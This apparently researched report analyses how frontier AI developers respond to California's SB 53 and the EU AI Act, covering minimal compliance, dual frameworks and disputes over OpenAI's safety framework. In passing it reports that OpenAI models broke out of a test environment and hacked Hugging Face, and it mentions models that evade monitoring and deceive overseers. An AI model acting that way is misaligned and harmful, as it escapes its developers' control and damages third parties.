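# How companies respond to binding safety rules: minimal compliance, selective inattention, co-option and containment

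## Binding rules and the ways a company can respond

A company can respond to a binding safety rule by changing how it works in a way that reduces the danger behind the rule, which is substantive compliance. It can also meet the rule's wording while leaving the danger roughly unchanged. Scholars of law, sociology and management have described this second response for decades, nearly always in industries older than artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, came under binding safety rules only recently. California's law on them took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's regulator gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

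Companies can respond to a binding rule in four ways that fall short of open defiance. Minimal compliance is doing only what the rule's text requires, as the company reads it. Selective inattention is failing to measure, look for or pass on facts that would trigger a duty. Co-option is winning over the overseer, or steering how the rule is written and interpreted in the company's favour. Containment is accepting a rule but confining it to a unit, a document or a class of products where it changes little.

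### What makes a rule binding

A rule binds a company if breaking it carries a sanction, such as a fine or a court order, regardless of who wrote the text. That matters in AI because the companies have written much of it themselves.

In the familiar kind of binding rule, the legislature decides what companies must do. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data on which they trained their systems. The statute lists the topics the summary must cover, which according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* include the sources and owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. Another kind of law leaves the content to the company, which must write and publish its own safety plan and commits an offence if it departs from it. A voluntary commitment, by contrast, is a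 public promise. A company that breaks it may lose face but faces no legal sanction.

A company's freedom to respond depends on the type of rule. Under a prescriptive law, it can argue about what the legislature's words mean. When a law requires a company to follow its own plan, the company chose the words, knows where they are vague, and can usually rewrite them. A company can simply withdraw a voluntary promise.

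In AI, the self-written plan is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. A typical framework starts from a harm, such as a model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the harm to become a serious prospect, and lists the tests that show whether a model has reached it. Each threshold comes with safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The framework also specifies who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. The company uses its own judgement at nearly every step.

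Developers published such frameworks before any law required it. California lawmakers acknowledged this in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They let companies keep writing their own frameworks and attached a penalty. A voluntary framework could therefore become a binding rule on 1 January 2026 without any change to its text.

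### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

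A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined that risk narrowly: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
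- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally. The statute itself sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. The company must review the framework once a year and may change it at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

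Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system card that developers already release with a model, which describes its tests and safeguards, can serve as this report. Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith and reasonable at the time is exempt.

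The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if, with reasonable cause, they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

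The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause names only large developers, so the statute sets no fine for smaller developers that breach their transparency duties.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the logic as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. The provisions that rely on companies are in force, but the government checks are new. Outsiders can see little of them, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised digest of incidents is not due until 2027. Since California passed its AI safety law, New York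 and Illinois have passed similar ones. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to follow its own framework, which OpenAI denies.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is more prescriptive. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 requires them, in outline, to evaluate the model (including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the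 risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Act leaves open how thorough an evaluation has to be. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a drafting process in which the companies took part, supplies the detail. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards, and to tracking and reporting serious incidents. Signing is optional but the duties in the Act are not, so a company that stays out has to show compliance some other way. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and is easy to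 confuse with this one.)

Officials are still settling what the Code means in practice. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes a meeting in July 2026 between the AI Office and the signatories. The Office said that data on how people use a model can form part of the risk assessment after release. It also wanted to allow "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under these clauses, a provider judges its model by the danger it adds to what is already on the market.

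Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, which is close to the revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. A company of that size risks about 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation in California and up to 3% in Europe. The gap widens as the company grows because California's maximum fine is a fixed sum.

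Enforcement so far has consisted of requests for information. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also covers an open letter from civil society groups, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, a weakness the EU shares with California.

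### Oliver's five responses

The standard classification of how organisations respond to such pressure comes from the management scholar Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991). Oliver argued that organisations choose how to respond. Earlier theorists had tended to assume that organisations conform, particularly in institutional theory, the branch of organisation studies that explains firms by the laws, norms and expectations around them. She ranked the responses from passive conformity to active resistance, with three tactics under each.

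| Response | Tactics | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Habit, imitation, compliance | Follows a norm without reflection; copies other organisations; knowingly obeys |
| Compromise | Balancing, pacifying, bargaining | Weighs rival demands against each other; conforms in part and placates; negotiates concessions |
| Avoidance | Concealing, buffering, escaping | Disguises non-conformity; shields its daily work from inspection; leaves the activity or place that the rule covers |
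| Defiance | Dismissing, challenging, attacking | Ignores the rule; contests it openly; denounces those behind it |
| Manipulation | Co-opting, influencing, controlling | Brings influential outsiders in; shapes the standards; dominates the body that applies them |

Oliver also proposed ten predictors, in five pairs. Resistance should be likelier when

- conforming earns the organisation little legitimacy and little money;
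- many parties make conflicting demands, and the organisation depends little on the party behind this one;
- the demand clashes with the organisation's goals and takes away much of its discretion;
- legal enforcement is weak and few peers have already conformed;
- the surroundings are predictable and organisations in the field have few ties to one another.

These were hypotheses, and the article contained no data to test them. It also gave no indication of their relative importance, which limits their use on a case like SB 53. The law leaves companies much discretion, and the large developers already had frameworks when it passed, so Oliver's scheme predicts little resistance. But the penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and a detailed framework can clash with the goal of releasing models quickly, so the scheme also predicts some resistance. A rule like this may plausibly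 draw little open defiance and more of the quiet responses.

### Where the quiet responses fit

Co-option here means steering the making or interpretation of a rule in the company's favour. Oliver uses the word more narrowly, for a manipulation tactic in which an organisation invites an influential outsider in, for example by offering a seat on its board. The broader sense also covers the tactics she calls "influencing" and "controlling", and its mildest forms overlap with bargaining. A company that answers a public consultation is trying to shape a rule, but nobody would call that capture.

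Containment is mostly what Oliver calls buffering, a form of avoidance. It is also partly compromise, because a company that contains a rule does accept it somewhere and may follow it scrupulously there. If the company moves risky work out of the rule's coverage altogether, Oliver would call this escape.

Selective inattention is also a form of avoidance, but none of the avoidance tactics matches it well. Concealment doesn't fit a company that never ran the test, because it has no result to conceal. Buffering is a closer match when one team knows something but the people who would have to act on it never learn of it.

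Minimal compliance fits Oliver's scale worst, because the scale measures how hard an organisation pushes back against a demand and does not measure the gap between a rule's text and its purpose. A company that does everything the text requires is complying in Oliver's sense, at the most passive end of the scale. If it knows that the text falls short of the purpose and deliberately does no more, it is closer to pacifying.

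For the same reason, the ranking is a poor guide to harm. A test that nobody ran may leave a greater danger in place than a lawsuit, which ranks higher on the scale but happens in public, where a judge can answer it. Companies also move along the scale. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and then, in August 2026, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

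### Two open refusals

Companies do sometimes resist openly. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. AB 2013 concerns training data and is not strictly a safety rule, but the case could affect safety rules. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the law took its property without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague.

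In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He ruled on whether xAI was likely to win and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

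The outcome depends heavily on which constitutional test the judges choose. SpaceXAI wants them to apply "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling using that test could undo the transparency duties in SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

On Oliver's scale this is a challenge, the middle form of defiance. It is harder to judge whether it is also bad faith. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, as Mondaq notes. That makes it hard to argue that a developer cannot comply, but it does not show that the state has the right to compel the disclosure. The legal theory is also not frivolous, because on 9 November 2026 the same appeals court held, by two votes to one, that parts of California's climate disclosure laws probably violate the First Amendment,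 though it let companies' duty to report their own emissions stand (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*).

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. That month xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. It is unclear whether Meta has since reconsidered, but the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026. Because the Code is voluntary, Meta broke no rule by declining to sign it, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of how the company treats binding rules.

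### Resistance and its look-alikes

Both companies gave their reasons in public, where others could test them. Companies do not announce the quiet responses, and what outsiders see could also have several innocent explanations.

The rule itself may be at fault. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the statute's definitions make that plausible. Of its four types of critical safety incident, two require death or bodily injury and one requires catastrophic harm. The remaining type, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. So if a developer filed no report after such an event, that alone would not be evidence of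 evasion.

Inability can also look like reluctance. For example, a company may lack a reliable test for a capability because nobody has invented one. Two facts help tell them apart: whether the company spent money and staff on the problem, and whether competitors with similar resources solved it. A company that honestly disagrees about what a rule means usually states its reading early, keeps to it when it is inconvenient, and accepts a ruling. Resistance is the better explanation when internal records contradict the company's public reason, or when its conduct improves only while it is being watched.

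Outsiders rarely have that kind of evidence. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, filed on 16 November 2026, is an example. Press coverage lists claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices and does not mention SB 53. The attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The questions, along with the dates and contents of the answers, would do much to show which account is right. Any charge of quiet resistance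 needs evidence of that sort to distinguish it from honest disagreement, inability or a badly written rule.

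## Minimal compliance: doing only what the text requires

Minimal compliance means that a company does only what the text requires, as the company reads it. This still reduces the danger if the rule is well drafted, but if the drafters left a gap, the danger remains even though the company has obeyed the law.

Suppose a rule requires developers, before releasing any new model, to test it for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. A company that complies minimally runs the test once and releases the model. A month later it trains the model further and doesn't test it again, because the rule doesn't cover further training.

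### Creative compliance, ritualism and breach

The same developer could call its next, much stronger system an "update", so that it never has a new model to test. The legal sociologist Doreen McBarnet called this creative compliance, which means escaping a rule's purpose while keeping to its letter. She developed the idea with Christopher Whelan in studies of British tax and accounting. In the 1980s, British company groups had to include their subsidiaries' debts in the group accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary mainly by share ownership and control of the board's membership. Firms set up companies they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, and borrowed through them. The accounts were lawful, but investors could not see the debt. Unlike a minimal complier, who accepts that the rule applies and does little, a creative complier tries to make sure it doesn't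 apply, and may spend a great deal on lawyers to do so.

Ritualism, which involves no such cunning, means continuing to follow the approved procedures after giving up on their goal. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), and John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite applied it to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), a study of nursing homes in the United States, England and Australia. A home that inspectors fault for neglecting a resident might write a new policy and keep more records, but care for the resident much as before. A ritualist developer runs the weapons test on every model, on time, but files the result where nobody who decides on releases will read it. It may do far more testing than the text requires.

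A developer that releases a model without the required test is clearly in breach. In other cases, the line between breach and minimal compliance depends on whose reading of the text is right, which only a court or regulator can settle. Until one does, a company acting on a reading that favours it could be in breach or minimally compliant.

A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, shows how hard it can be to classify a company's compliance. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the watchdog group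 the Midas Project, that when the group asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's first answer was accurate. If it was, the dispute is about what counts as a material increase. If Gallagher's inference is right, Google covered a new model with an old model's documentation, which would be creative compliance at best.

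Minimal compliance has a reasonable defence. Legislators choose the words and companies plan around them. If a company could be punished for missing an unwritten purpose, it would never know in advance what was lawful. A legislature may also deliberately require little. The defence is weaker under SB 53, where the company itself writes the text it must follow.

### Why effort goes where the regulator looks

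*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models the tendency to do only what is required, with employment in mind. An employer pays a worker who divides her effort between two tasks, only the first of which the employer can measure. The worker does some of the second anyway, out of interest or professional pride, but the more she does of one task, the more burdensome the other becomes. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

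The question is how strongly the employer should reward the measured task. In simplified notation, the best rate of reward is

a = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. k is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. R is the cost of making a cautious worker's pay depend on a noisy measurement. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2) and each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other (k = 0.5), the top line is zero. The employer then does best to offer no reward for the measured task, even though it is valuable and easy to measure.

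In AI safety, a regulator can easily check whether a developer published a framework, filed a report on time and ran the listed tests, but it is much harder to check whether the testers tried seriously to make the model misbehave. If the same few people do both kinds of work in the weeks before a launch, k is high, and heavier penalties for missing paperwork could leave the model less safe. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies apply here too: measuring the neglected task better, weakening the incentives on the measured one, or giving the two tasks to different people.

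The analogy fits companies less well because they can hire more people, while a worker's hours are limited. If a developer hires ten compliance officers to write its reports, its safety researchers lose little time and k is close to zero. The model therefore explains more when people who can do the unchecked work are scarce, and nobody seems to have measured that scarcity at a frontier developer.

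A small example from xAI is consistent with minimal compliance but does not prove it. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes to be true. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One would expect a score just under the limit if engineers had targeted it, but a single score could also reflect luck or a real improvement in honesty. The framework was voluntary at the time, so xAI did not risk a fine.

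### What a fine has to outweigh

A capped fine can make even open breach cheaper than delay. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gives the standard calculation. A company that cares only about money will break a rule when its gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. To deter the company, that probability must therefore be at least the gain divided by the fine.

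Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year gains $10 million by releasing a model before a required safeguard is ready. The table compares that gain with the maximum fines in California and the EU.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Probability of punishment that cancels a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None: the company keeps $9 million even if punishment is certain |
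| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 100% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 1.7%, or about 1 in 60 |

California has considered a penalty that grows with the size of the project. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $500 million, a first fine could be $50 million, and a 20% chance of paying it would cancel a $10 million gain from breaking the rule.

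The example is simplified, and the gain it assumes is small. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If a week's head start were worth $100 million, the European fine would deter the company only if the chance of punishment were at least one in six. The European figure is also a maximum, and if the regulator usually imposed a tenth of it, the chance of punishment would have to be ten times higher to deter the company. California's fines could add up because the state fines each violation separately, but nobody knows yet how a court would count violations. The Midas Project alleges three violations by OpenAI in the dispute over risk tiers described below, which would bring fines of at most $3 million in total.

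The probability depends on whether someone notices and brings a case, and on whether a court rejects the company's reading of the rule. A company whose reading has a three in four chance of surviving faces a quarter of the deterrent. In the European example, the chance of being brought to court would have to rise from 1.7% to 6.7% to make up for this. Vague wording weakens the deterrent against doing less, and under SB 53 the company supplies much of the wording. The chance of getting caught is also hard to estimate. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stricter rules, but nothing in the statute contradicts it on this point.

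Developers that break safety rules also risk more than fines. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, brought under laws other than SB 53, seeks the company's profits from the practices it challenges, the Associated Press reports. That remedy would remove the gain from a violation even if the fine were small. Customers and staff may also leave, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. We therefore can't predict from the size of the fine alone that developers will break SB 53, but its size suggests that where they comply, the $1 million fine is probably not the main reason.

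### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no limit on how large the difference may be, so an employer can publish an alarming result, keep using the tool, and still comply fully with the law. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

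Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. A covered tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which under the city's rules means, roughly, that its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to disclose that conclusion to anyone.

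For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for the audit summaries and notices. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues argued that this finding doesn't establish mass law-breaking. An employer whose audit the students did not find may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere they missed. They called this "null compliance", a state in which an outsider cannot tell a company that has broken the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give to the tool's score, which the employer knows and an outsider does not. The employer also has a motive to decide that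 the law doesn't apply, because a published table showing that its tool favours one group could become evidence in a discrimination suit.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the same law and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

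The auditors did not confirm the 17 potential violations either. But they had official access and reviewed companies that the department had already passed, so the gap between one and 17 makes it likely that some of the silence Wright and colleagues recorded was plain breach. The two studies do not settle how much was breach and how much was a narrow but lawful reading. They do show that the probability of being caught, in Becker's calculation, falls when a law depends on complaints from rejected candidates, who rarely learn that software ranked them.

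SB 53 makes it easier for outsiders to tell which developers must publish a framework. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue are numerical, and competitors and critics know roughly where a large frontier developer stands, so the developer can't quietly decide that it needs no framework. Disputes then shift to what the published framework means, and watchdogs can cite its text.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one sentence

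The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned OpenAI's own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but chose to be cautious because it could not rule it out.

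Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards. Some protect against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. These apply when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, which broke its own framework and therefore SB 53.

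OpenAI had addressed this point before anyone raised it, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and promised to clarify this in future versions. In Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

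The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is a strong criticism because SB 53 lets developers amend their frameworks at any time, so OpenAI could easily have corrected the sentence. But that also counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. A company planning to skip a safeguard would have had good reason to edit the text first, so it is plausible that this was an oversight that someone noticed late.

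OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. Other results in the system card point both ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI's own engineers wrote that its performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular gave it a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and it solved none of them. A company can honestly conclude from such evidence that a model falls short, but not with much confidence. OpenAI had treated the same kind of doubt about the model's cyber capability differently, rating it High because it could not rule that level out.

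Whether OpenAI complied then depends almost entirely on how one reads the framework. The company had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and by its own account this fell short of what a formal report on safeguards for internal use would need. If the framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had them; if it did not, OpenAI had broken no commitment and had been working on the problem before any rule required it to. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but nobody has brought a case that would settle whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

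The argument returned in July, after the Hugging Face hack. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who pointed out that OpenAI had excused itself in February because the model lacked long-range autonomy. "So where are the safeguards now?" he asked. The models in the July incident, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the condition looked satisfied even on OpenAI's narrower reading. The company did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, but said it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

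Johnston conceded that vague wording left OpenAI some room for interpretation on that point too. The Critical level requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the July attack were severe enough.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a new legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declared it to be both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI said it designed the document "to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". The Preparedness Framework would continue alongside it, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

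The new framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each category except manipulation, it describes three tiers of rising capability. In the months after its publication, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6, and in September GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that none of the three system cards assigned, or even mentioned, a tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Johnston said that companies may choose the rules but must then follow them.

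OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The strength of that answer varies by category. For cyber offence, the missing label makes little practical difference. Tier 2 repeats OpenAI's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 does the same for Critical. So when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, anyone with both documents could work out that it was in Tier 3. The biological and chemical tiers correspond to OpenAI's levels in a similar way, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High in that domain. OpenAI could fairly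 say that it had published the substance of those assessments under other names.

The Preparedness Framework covers loss of control only in part, through its category for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI did report on for GPT-5.6. But the loss-of-control tiers also describe whether a model can evade monitoring and deceive the people overseeing it. The Midas Project points out that the framework contains no assessment of loss of control as such, a danger that the Hugging Face incident had just made concrete.

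The framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defense even here. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers, apart from those on self-improvement, "remain exploratory". But the same document says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a large developer's transparency report must address the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control as it described, it should have published at least a summary of the result. If it made no such assessment, its description of its own practice was inaccurate.

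OpenAI could escape that dilemma if the tiers appear in a separate report that the Midas Project missed. That is possible in principle, because OpenAI treats the report containing its results as the equivalent of California's transparency report and says that it "also" publishes details in system cards. But the separate report would have to be public too, and OpenAI didn't point to one in its replies to Fortune. On the public evidence, the complaint about loss of control is stronger than the one about the other categories. It is also stronger than the February complaint, because it doesn't depend on choosing between two readings of one sentence.

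No court or regulator had publicly ruled on either dispute by late November 2026.

### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document for California's SB 53. As a result, their voluntary frameworks either did not become binding or did not stay binding, although it had seemed likely when the law passed that developers' voluntary frameworks would become binding.

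Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for it and announced that its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the legal definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

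Almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI named a document separate from its Preparedness Framework as its framework under the law. In February, Nolan had reported that the commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding under California law. In July, Nolan described the same framework as a voluntary commitment, although the law had not changed. An argument like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would now be harder to make, because the new framework lists no specific safeguards for each tier. It commits OpenAI to applying "appropriate" mitigations and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. There is no public evidence that the February dispute prompted the change. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and Europe.

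Gallagher objects that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary one, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. Only the legal document carries a sanction, and it is vague. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. The Midas Project is a campaigning critic of these companies, but the basic pattern is visible in the documents themselves, including OpenAI's.

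The companies have a reasonable case. A voluntary policy can set targets the company might not reach, cover dangers outside the legal definitions, and change as the science does. If every ambitious sentence exposed the company to a fine, its lawyers would cut those sentences and the public would learn less. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures rather than stretch it to cover every legal obligation.

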